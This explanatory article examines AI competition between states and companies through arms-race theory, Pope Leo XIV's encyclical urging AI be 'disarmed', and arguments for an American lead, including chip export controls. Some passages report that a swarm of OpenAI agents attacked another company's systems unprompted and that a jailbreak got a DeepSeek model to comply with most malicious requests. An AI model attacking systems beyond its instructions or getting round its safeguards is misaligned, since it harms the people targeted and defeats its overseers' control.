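# Competition as a driver of AI development, and proposals to "disarm" AI

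## What counts as competition in AI, and what disarmament means

Competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is rivalry between states, and between companies, to develop or use AI before others do. Armies want it for weapons and faster decisions, companies want customers and investment, and both governments and companies have an interest in what people know and believe. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV named these military, economic and cognitive rivalries in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), and called on the world to "disarm" AI. Other people propose narrower measures, such as a ban on certain weapons or limits on the most capable systems, while some think the safest course is to win the competition.

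Arms-control specialists use "race" and "disarm" in fairly settled senses, while people debating AI use them more loosely. People who seem to disagree about policy sometimes mean different things by the same word.

### Three arenas, one technology

Military competition in AI predates the current excitement about the technology. The crew of a US Navy warship can switch its defence system to a mode that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself, because several may arrive at once and too fast for people to respond. This is a narrow case of an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on such weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that countries have had defences of this kind since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automated modes in war.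 At the time of that interview, most of the drones over Ukraine still had remote human pilots and so fell outside the definition. Scharre worries about an "arms race in speed", in which one side gains time by letting machines decide and the other comes under pressure to do the same, even if its officers distrust the machines' decisions.

Economic competition in AI is mostly between companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared a "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI was then reporting 800 million weekly users and counting on raising another $100 billion. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business.

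Cognitive competition is rivalry over knowledge, attention and belief, including the use of AI to persuade. Clear examples are harder to find. In its July 2017 national AI plan, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability (quoted from DigiChina's English *Full Translation*, 2017). A government's plan to monitor its own public's mood is only part of what the term covers. The contest between ChatGPT and Google Search is arguably another part, since the company whose product answers a question has some influence over what the person asking comes to believe.

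The arenas overlap because the same technology can be used in each of them. A large language model, for example, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A bank could use it to write software, an intelligence service could use the same model to translate and sort intercepted messages, and a political campaign could use it to write a different appeal for every voter. None of them would need to train a new model, because they could change the instructions, data and tools around it. Technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but a nuclear weapon is a specific military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with applications across the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found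 this difference among the most common objections to the comparison. China's planners treated the overlap between civilian and military uses as an advantage and called for "two-way conversion" of military and civilian results.

### The systems and what goes into them

Proposals to limit AI usually apply only to certain kinds. Many apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model may qualify one year and not the next. Other proposals apply to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

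Capability is hard to measure in advance, so many proposals instead measure compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> in about 116 days. Compute interests negotiators because it depends on chips, which are physical objects with a traceable supply chain. Several of the proposals in Hatz's review would govern advanced chips much as nuclear treaties govern the uranium and plutonium that bombs require.

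The finished model is much easier to copy. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. If a developer releases them as open weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot take the copies back.

### Arms races and technology races

An arms race is a rapid build-up of military capability by rivals, each responding to the other. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations handbook of arms-control terms, stress that countries in political conflict arm because each perceives that the other is arming. Two countries that both buy more tanks for unconnected reasons are not in an arms race. Tulliu and Schmalberger say an arms race can lead to war in two ways. It increases the temptation to strike first while an advantage lasts, and it makes accidents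 and misreadings more likely because each side takes the other's weapons as evidence of hostile intent.

A technology race is competition to develop or adopt a general technology first, whether or not it is a weapon. Two companies hurrying to release a better chatbot are in a technology race. An arms race, such as two armies building drone swarms in response to each other, can take place within a technology race. Hatz reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though politicians and journalists often do.

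### Why rivals may race when both would rather not

States that want only safety can still end up in an arms race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. That navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had cause to fear it whatever the British intended. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon that could only be aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that German command of the sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin.

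This is the security dilemma. It is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with general-purpose AI, because a data centre looks much the same whether its model is used to design medicines or plan attacks.

The prisoner's dilemma is a simpler model that isolates the incentives. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. In the version here, two rivals, A and B, each choose once between racing and restraint. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

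| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This can happen even if neither misjudges the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, each player has to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work.

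The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for real rivals. The table describes one round in which the two sides can't communicate or check what the other is doing. Communication alone changes little, because A still does better by breaking a promise. Checking matters more, because if B can see A racing and respond before A has gained anything, A can't get the 5 and has to choose between 3 and 1.

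The incentive to race also depends on whether the game is repeated. Suppose that B responds to a single act of racing by racing in every later round. By racing now, A gains 2 points this round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always *p*, A can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) later rounds, so A does better by racing only when *p* is below one half. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades therefore have a reason to hold back, but a state that believes the first superintelligence would settle the contest for good does not, because it expects only one round.

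The payoffs are also open to argument. Changing both 5s to 2s makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. The game then becomes what Jervis and others call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Both sides now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it can still fail, because A does better to restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. People who expect superintelligence to bring its makers lasting supremacy are assuming the first table's payoffs, while those who expect it to be uncontrollable and harm its makers along with everybody else are assuming a stag hunt or something milder.

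Jervis thought the strongest force in the security dilemma was the fear of restraining alone, the 0 in the table. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. American officials disagreed on this point when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States had enough margin to live with a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A two-player table leaves out a good deal, notably that a government competing with another may have several companies racing one another inside its borders.

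### Disarmament and its neighbours

Diplomats have several tools for getting out of such traps. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Disarmament in Modern History*, a teaching unit, separates the main ones by their aims. Disarmament is meant to eliminate a whole category of weapon, as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons do. Arms control limits numbers or activities, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian nuclear weapons, and may leave large arsenals in place. In a preface to Tulliu and Schmalberger's handbook, the retired ambassador Jim Leonard complained that the agreements at the end of the Cold War were arms control and left an enormous and still dangerous stockpile.

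Non-proliferation means preventing weapons from spreading to those who lack them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, states with nuclear weapons agreed not to help them do so, and both pledged to negotiate towards complete nuclear disarmament. Controls that keep advanced AI chips from certain buyers are based on similar reasoning.

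Confidence-building measures are steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, that lower the risk of war by mistake without limiting any capability. *Transparency and Confidence-Building*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes their purpose as reducing "ambiguities and suspicions". The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Table of Arms Control, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Instruments and Regimes* lists the Soviet-American hotline agreement of 1963 as a confidence-building measure.

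The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium warns that people often use "arms control" loosely to mean any of the three aims in its table. Leo XIV's use of "disarm" is even further from the treaty sense. He wants to free AI from the drive for military, economic and cognitive dominance without rejecting the technology, whereas states have tried to eliminate nerve gas. No existing treaty has an aim like his.

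### How people came to speak of an "AI arms race"

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers used "arms race" literally. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures, concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It expressly excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets people choose. The signatories argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". They also argued that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

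Two years later, governments were talking about AI as a whole. China's State Council called it "a new focus of international competition" in its July 2017 plan and set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The plan covered national defence, but its numerical targets were industrial, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". This remark was quoted more widely than the rest of what he said. Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised to share Russian know-how if Russia came to lead.

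OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought this language into business. When Microsoft unveiled a search engine built on OpenAI's technology the following February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today", according to GeekWire, a technology news site. The newsletter Platformer headlined its report on the launch *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*, using "arms race" to mean competition between search engines.

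According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026), Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the first industrial revolution, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Leo XIV discussed weapons, markets and minds together, which covered all the senses the phrase had gained since 2015. He also addressed people outside government. *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026) reports that he wants citizens and AI builders to share in decisions that technology companies now largely make.

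### Five positions

Leo and those who agree with him want to free AI as a whole from the pursuit of dominance. Advocates of winning answer that a country that holds back gives the lead to a less scrupulous rival. Campaigners for weapons bans would prohibit particular military uses, especially autonomous weapons, and leave the rest of AI alone. Supporters of an international limit would cap or halt the most capable systems, whoever builds them. Proponents of deterrence and confidence-building expect the competition to continue. They would use threats of retaliation or sabotage, along with hotlines and advance notice, to keep it from ending in war or in one side's supremacy. These groups disagree partly about facts: whether there is a race and who drives it, whether competition makes developers less careful, how much the contest for attention and belief shapes AI, whether anyone can verify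 compliance with limits on a technology with so many civilian uses, and whether rivals would keep an agreement.

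## The case for disarming AI as a whole

Leo XIV starts with the rivalry that makes people build dangerous AI systems, while most proposals for restraining AI focus on limiting a dangerous kind of system. He objects to this rivalry even where nobody is building a weapon. He addressed *Magnifica Humanitas* to everyone, and readers can assess most of what he says about AI without sharing his faith.

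### From rivalry to the right to govern

Leo defines disarming AI in paragraph 110, which the Jesuit magazine America (2026) reprinted in its commentary. He argues there that "the mentality of 'armed' competition" drives people in all three arenas to race to build more powerful algorithms and collect larger datasets.

Leo also objects to what happens once somebody gets ahead. He wants to discredit the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". If one company's model came to answer most of a country's questions about medicine, law and elections, the company's engineers would have to decide which sources it relies on and which requests it refuses. They would have that job because they were good at training models, even though no voter gave it to them.

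Leo makes the same complaint about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values their developers intend. He writes in paragraph 107 that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. In the same passage, quoted in PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*, he calls for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. He therefore wants regulation, but in paragraph 110 he calls regulation alone "insufficient". Even if a regulator made every new model pass a safety test, the same few companies could keep racing for dominance with the models that passed.

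The Holy See led the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge on principles such as accountability, inclusiveness, impartiality and privacy. Cusimano Love lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce among the signatories. Microsoft signed in 2020, and none of those four principles prevented it from declaring a race in internet search three years later.

Leo wants to free AI from "monopolistic control", open it to debate and restore it to the many cultures that will live with it. But debate takes time, and developers that delay lose ground to competitors. Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel, a technological project driven by pride, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls, a slower job that the whole community shared. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, takes the practical message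 to be that everyone should slow down and think.

Breaking monopolies may conflict with slowing AI development. A government that dislikes depending on a few foreign companies could read paragraph 110 as a reason to finance its own frontier model, which would add a competitor to the race. Releasing open weights would also weaken a monopoly, but nobody could recall the model later, whatever a public debate concluded. Leo seems to want a different kind of openness, in which people outside the companies have a say in what the companies do. That would require an institution with authority over the companies, and the outcome would depend heavily on which institution it was.

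### The launch and the nuclear comparison

Leo presented the encyclical himself on 25 May, a step that Cusimano Love calls unprecedented. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) acknowledged that "disarmed" was a strong word and said he had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences. Leo had used similar language before. Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about him, told PBS that on the day of Leo's election in May 2025 the pope had spoken of a peace that was "unarmed and disarming".

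In the speech he compared AI with nuclear technology. He said the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because it knows that any great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. AI, he said, similarly needs to be freed from the logics that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death". He added that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

The Holy See wants to abolish nuclear weapons, and in paragraph 194 Leo XIV rejects the belief that nuclear deterrence is indispensable to security. But he would keep nuclear energy and put it to common use. He takes much the same view of AI and welcomes its uses in fields such as medicine. He told the audience that disarming "is not enough" and that "we must build."

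Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke at the same event. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, said that every frontier developer, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, pride, and ambition. He said good intentions do not remove these influences, so the world needs informed critics whom the incentives cannot sway.

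This is useful testimony for Leo's account of what drives AI development because it comes from someone inside the competition who gains little by admitting it, although a company can benefit somewhat from a reputation for candour. Olah's remedy is weaker than Leo's because critics can tell a company that it is failing, but they can't make it safe for that company to slow down while its rivals carry on. Olah also didn't offer to slow down, and spoke instead of making AI go well "if this technology is coming".

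Wagman (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling AI companies "the next tier of risk". Anthropic has also faced government pressure. According to *Moral Agents*, The Catholic University of America's interview with the theologian Charles Camosy, the company signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of War in 2025 and later went to court against the department. Catholic theologians, philosophers and ethicists filed a brief in the case.

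### Which demands could become law

Leo is most specific about war. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops summarises three requirements from paragraph 200: a human being must always be accountable through a clear chain of responsibility, lethal force must stay under human control, and countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

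A legislature could require accountability without waiting for other countries. It could make the armed forces record who authorised each strike, what the AI system recommended and what data it used, so that investigators could trace a mistake to the people responsible.

A requirement for human control is harder to draft. Leo's phrase, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), is "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The US military already has a similar rule, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. Craig Albert, who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, complains in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026) that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". He also points out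 that an officer short of time may approve strikes mechanically. If the software misidentified the target several steps earlier, the officer has little chance of noticing. An effective law would probably have to specify how much time and information the officer gets, and whether the officer can be penalised for refusing to approve a strike.

The shared framework needs other governments to take part. The Vatican had asked for one before. Pope Francis made appeals about autonomous weapons in 2024, and according to Catholic Moral Theology, a blog by Catholic ethicists, the Holy See called for a permanent ban on lethal autonomous weapons the same year. The United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025.

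Some of Leo's demands outside war could also become law. Scheffer writes that Leo calls for transparent supply chains, ethical due diligence, and cooperation among digital platforms to counter what he calls new forms of slavery in the digital economy. Legislators know how to write such reporting duties. Leo also wants public oversight of data and technology. Competition authorities can act against monopolies, but they usually look for harm to customers or rivals, whereas Leo objects that private companies end up governing.

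Laws can reduce the rewards of winning. If a leading developer had to offer its model to competitors on equal terms, for example, dominance would be worth less to it. But no law can make an executive stop wanting to win, or make the public stop deferring to whoever builds the best model. Leo's most enforceable demands concern weapons, and many others had already made similar demands, while his more distinctive claims about markets and minds depend largely on persuasion.

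### A Catholic case for military AI

Albert agrees with Leo that machines should not make lethal decisions and that nobody should use fully autonomous weapons. But he wants democracies to develop other military uses of AI under strict rules. He argues that authoritarian governments and armed groups are already racing to exploit the technology without ethical limits, and that a democracy that abstained would endanger the people Leo wants to protect. Ukraine is a hard case for anyone who disagrees. Scheffer, who is sympathetic to the encyclical, writes that few would deny AI-equipped drones to a nation fighting for its survival.

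Leo partly answers this by keeping the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense" (paragraph 192) and subjecting military AI to "the most rigorous ethical constraints" (paragraph 197). Those constraints would make little sense if he ruled out every military use. Albert thinks this leaves little room for military AI. He accepts that Leo may mean to hold development back, and respectfully disagrees if so.

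In paragraphs 204 and 205, Leo also distinguishes false realism from healthy realism. Cusimano Love reads the false kind as the belief that conflict is inevitable and that everyone should therefore arm. Leo denies that peace is utopian and looks to diplomacy. His phrase "verifiable guarantees" in paragraph 218 suggests that he doesn't expect rivals to rely on each other's promises.

This answers the charge that Leo wants good states to disarm and hope for the best, but it doesn't settle what they should do before an agreement exists. Many governments would rely on deterrence, but Leo rejects nuclear deterrence. A state could adopt human control and traceable decisions without waiting for an agreement. It would lose some speed, and whether that matters depends on how often a few seconds decide a battle.

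Albert also argues that military AI could spare civilians. Software might identify targets more accurately, detect civilians gathered around one, estimate the damage to nearby buildings and allow a smaller strike. He claims only that AI has this capacity, and concedes that the evidence does not show that it reduces civilian deaths. He also says that the recent wars in Gaza and Iran support the pope's warning.

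Leo expects AI to make conflict faster and more impersonal and to lower the threshold for violence (paragraph 198). Both men could be right. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Leo's worry is mainly about how often people will fight, so evidence about the accuracy of individual strikes can't settle the dispute.

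They also disagree about just war theory, the Catholic tradition that permits war only under conditions such as grave aggression, the failure of peaceful alternatives and a serious prospect of success. Leo calls it "outdated" because leaders have used it to justify any kind of war and better tools, such as diplomacy, now exist. Albert answers that aggressors have modern tools too, and that fighting sometimes prevents more harm than refusing to fight. They may disagree less than it seems, since Cusimano Love, who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, argues that Leo is putting peace first without abolishing the tradition, and notes that he leaves room for a defence like Ukraine's.

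In practice, Albert's programme would satisfy much of paragraph 200. He wants enforceable rules on human control, auditing, testing, legal review and democratic oversight, and he wants Congress to withhold money from military AI programmes that do not comply. He also wants the United States to make such standards a condition for joint operations, intelligence sharing and defence purchasing. He says democracies should adopt them among themselves even if authoritarian states refuse. Albert thinks he differs from Leo mainly in having more confidence that guardrails can work.

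### Is "disarm" too broad to guide policy?

Leo's sympathisers interpret "disarm" differently. America takes it to mean chiefly human strategies for countering the worst effects of runaway AI on communities. Scheffer suggests that the whole encyclical could pass for an updated statement of corporate social responsibility, and Cusimano Love places it in the Church's long effort to build a just peace. Each reading would give a minister trying to carry out the pope's wishes different tasks. Next Century Foundation, a conflict-resolution group, objects that dignity, transparency and accountability are abstract terms that need concrete applications.

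In Leo's defence, he said at the launch that the Church does not claim to have technical answers. An encyclical is meant to guide consciences for decades, while a rule about training compute might be obsolete in two years. Paragraph 200 is also fairly concrete. The objection is stronger outside war. To apply paragraph 110 to the AI industry, somebody has to decide how large a market share counts as monopolistic control, which models the public should debate before release, and who can overrule a developer that disagrees. People who fully accept the paragraph could reasonably give opposite answers to these questions.

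### How Washington and the technology industry responded

The US government's first reactions were mixed. Vice-President J.D. Vance, a Catholic convert and former venture capitalist, called what he had read "profound". He added that if humanity gets through the AI age successfully, the Church's moral leadership will deserve much of the credit, according to *US V-P Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times. Guldogan (2026), in *US vice president praises Pope Leo’s AI warnings*, notes that Vance had seen only summaries and excerpts. Vance also said that new technologies meant the just war doctrine needed an update, a milder claim than Leo's. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was more critical. He said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's role, according to Catholic Culture's *VP Vance calls Pope Leo’s AI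 warnings ‘profound’* (2026).

Cusimano Love reports that some people in Silicon Valley likewise told the pope to stick to his own field. Others came to support him. McLellan (2026) found in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its launch.

Such praise commits nobody to anything, and US military planning seems to be moving in the opposite direction. Albert cites reporting on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which envisages AI starting an action while a human monitors it, whereas under the earlier approach a human started it.

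## The case for winning the competition

Albert wants democracies to develop military AI under strict rules. Many American officials, and some of the people who build AI, argue more broadly that the safest course is for the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China in AI as a whole. They expect AI to determine economic and military power, and they don't expect rivals to stop developing it. They think a democracy would use a lead more safely than an autocracy would, and that a large lead would allow more time for safety work. They therefore argue that rules that slow the United States and its allies help China.

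Few people give these arguments equal weight. President Trump talks mostly about what the winner would gain and about critics who he says help China. Anthropic talks more about which political system leads in AI, and by how much.

### The race in American policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, partly out of fear that Germany would build them first.

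The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 measures. According to a hostile commentary in Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. The November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission also described a race for technological dominance and compared its task to the Manhattan Project. It launched a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which is much more limited than a crash programme for AGI.

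Trump was blunter. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "sick conspiracy" against AI, as Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reports. Later that month he said there would probably be no second place, which describes the one-round game discussed earlier, in which nobody has a reason to hold back.

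His policy is milder than his language. In the same week, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its terms: internal controls on models, outside auditors, and a board committee at each company to oversee both. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

### Why it might matter who gets there first

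AI could change military power by speeding up the science behind weapons. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of advances in finding submarines. The United States keeps part of its nuclear arsenal in submarines because they are hard to find. Before the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, detection science would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired. A country that reached that point a few years before its rival could threaten weapons that the rival had counted on to survive.

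A nearer example comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into American infrastructure while the defenders had nothing comparable.

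A lead may also grow on its own. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better training methods, and its models can then help design their successors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Pruet and colleagues cite the series as an example of the view that even a small early lead gives a decisive advantage.

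Pruet and colleagues are much less sure. They interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom claimed to be able to predict how AI would change the balance of power. Several thought adoption would matter most. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If Danzig is right, the country with the best model could still lose to a country that puts a slightly worse model to use sooner.

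Supporters of winning think rivals clearly would not stop. China's government has had a target date for AI leadership since 2017. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepts the need for "some guardrails" but says losing the American edge would itself be a national security threat. Even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

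### Why a democracy

Anthropic's first argument against a Chinese lead in AI concerns repression. An authoritarian government needs many people to watch, censor and arrest everyone else, which has limited how much it can repress. Powerful AI could do much of this work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and monitor communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. It also argues that whoever builds the most advanced AI systems will shape the rules for everyone else's systems as well as their own.

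Its second argument is that American developers take more care over safety than Chinese ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

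These figures measure misuse, so they provide little evidence about whether developers can control what they build. The American record on control is poor. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

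In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in frontier models does not obviously lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

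The claim that a democracy's lead is safer also depends on courts, legislatures and a free press being able to restrain an elected government that misuses AI. A president who says that he is the only guardrail AI needs is asking people to trust him instead, which is a weaker reason to prefer an American lead.

### What a lead is for

In a close race, developers are tempted to release models before testing them properly, and governments are reluctant to require tests. Anthropic makes this argument in its policy paper and concludes that democracies should try to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Aschenbrenner likewise argued in 2024 that a two-year lead would leave time for safety work, while a two-month lead would leave none. Anthropic adds that China would be more willing to discuss safety if it were well behind. That could be true, but a government that thinks it is falling behind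 might also take greater risks to catch up.

Opponents of regulation argue that restricting the country that leads in AI helps the country behind it. Leavy (2026) makes this claim in the title of a piece siding with Trump, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The claim is strongest for a rule that delays training in only one country. A rule that requires a security audit might delay the leader by a few weeks but make its models harder to steal, which would protect its lead.

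Anthropic's own account of how China keeps up raises a further difficulty. It says Chinese companies practise distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, and open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. To the extent that these companies progress by copying, they would slow down if the leading companies did. The strength of this objection depends on how much of Chinese progress comes from copying, which is uncertain.

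### The defence version

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that the United States has already fallen behind in the areas that matter. He says the American military still depends on expensive crewed ships and aircraft, while Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and redesigns them within weeks as conditions at the front change. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to raise its drone production to 300,000 by 2027, a number Ukraine would reach in a month at most. Ferguson estimates that China will make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026.

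Ferguson argues that cheap drones need AI because nobody can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons by hand, and because an attack by 10,000 of them would unfold faster than people could react. Onboard AI also lets a drone keep flying after the enemy jams its radio link. He thinks military strength will depend on four things: the capacity to manufacture drones, AI and the data centres behind it, combat data, and the ability to overcome generals and contractors who resist change. China is ahead in manufacturing but lacks combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979. Ukraine has the best combat data in the world, which is one reason Ferguson wants the United States to treat it as a vital ally.

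Some of this is speculative. Ferguson says the United States lost its recent war with Iran. He believes it would have won with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, which nobody can check. His figures for Ukrainian strikes come largely from Ukrainian officials. The production gap is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for anyone who equates winning with having the best language model. Ferguson also rejects arms control for AI weapons, arguing that their components are already widespread and that inspections would invite spying.

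### Keeping chips from rivals

A country can widen its lead in AI by developing the technology faster or by slowing its rival. The United States tries to slow China mainly by controlling chip exports. The Commerce Department sets performance thresholds, and a company needs a licence to sell China a chip that exceeds them, which officials can refuse. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Other controls restrict chipmaking machines. China has no access to the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and it can't yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips require.

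In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Officials can't do much about China's supply of talented engineers or cheap electricity, but they can restrict access to the crucial equipment because a handful of companies in allied countries make it. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

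Even people who want the United States to win disagree sharply about how well the controls have worked. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful", while Ferguson writes of their "long-standing failure" and says that China's AI industry is approaching parity. Anthropic judges the controls by counting chips, and Ferguson by what Chinese companies have built. Both have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Ferguson owns a stake in Nvidia. However, his complaint that Western firms undermined the controls does little to help Nvidia, which sells chips.

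They agree that the controls leak. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to American officials and news reports, DeepSeek trained a model on banned chips. Chinese companies could also avoid the controls legally, because US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic.

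In May 2026 Anthropic urged the government to close this route and spend more on enforcement. It expected these measures to slow Chinese progress. Its best evidence is that executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of chips is a main constraint and blame the controls for it.

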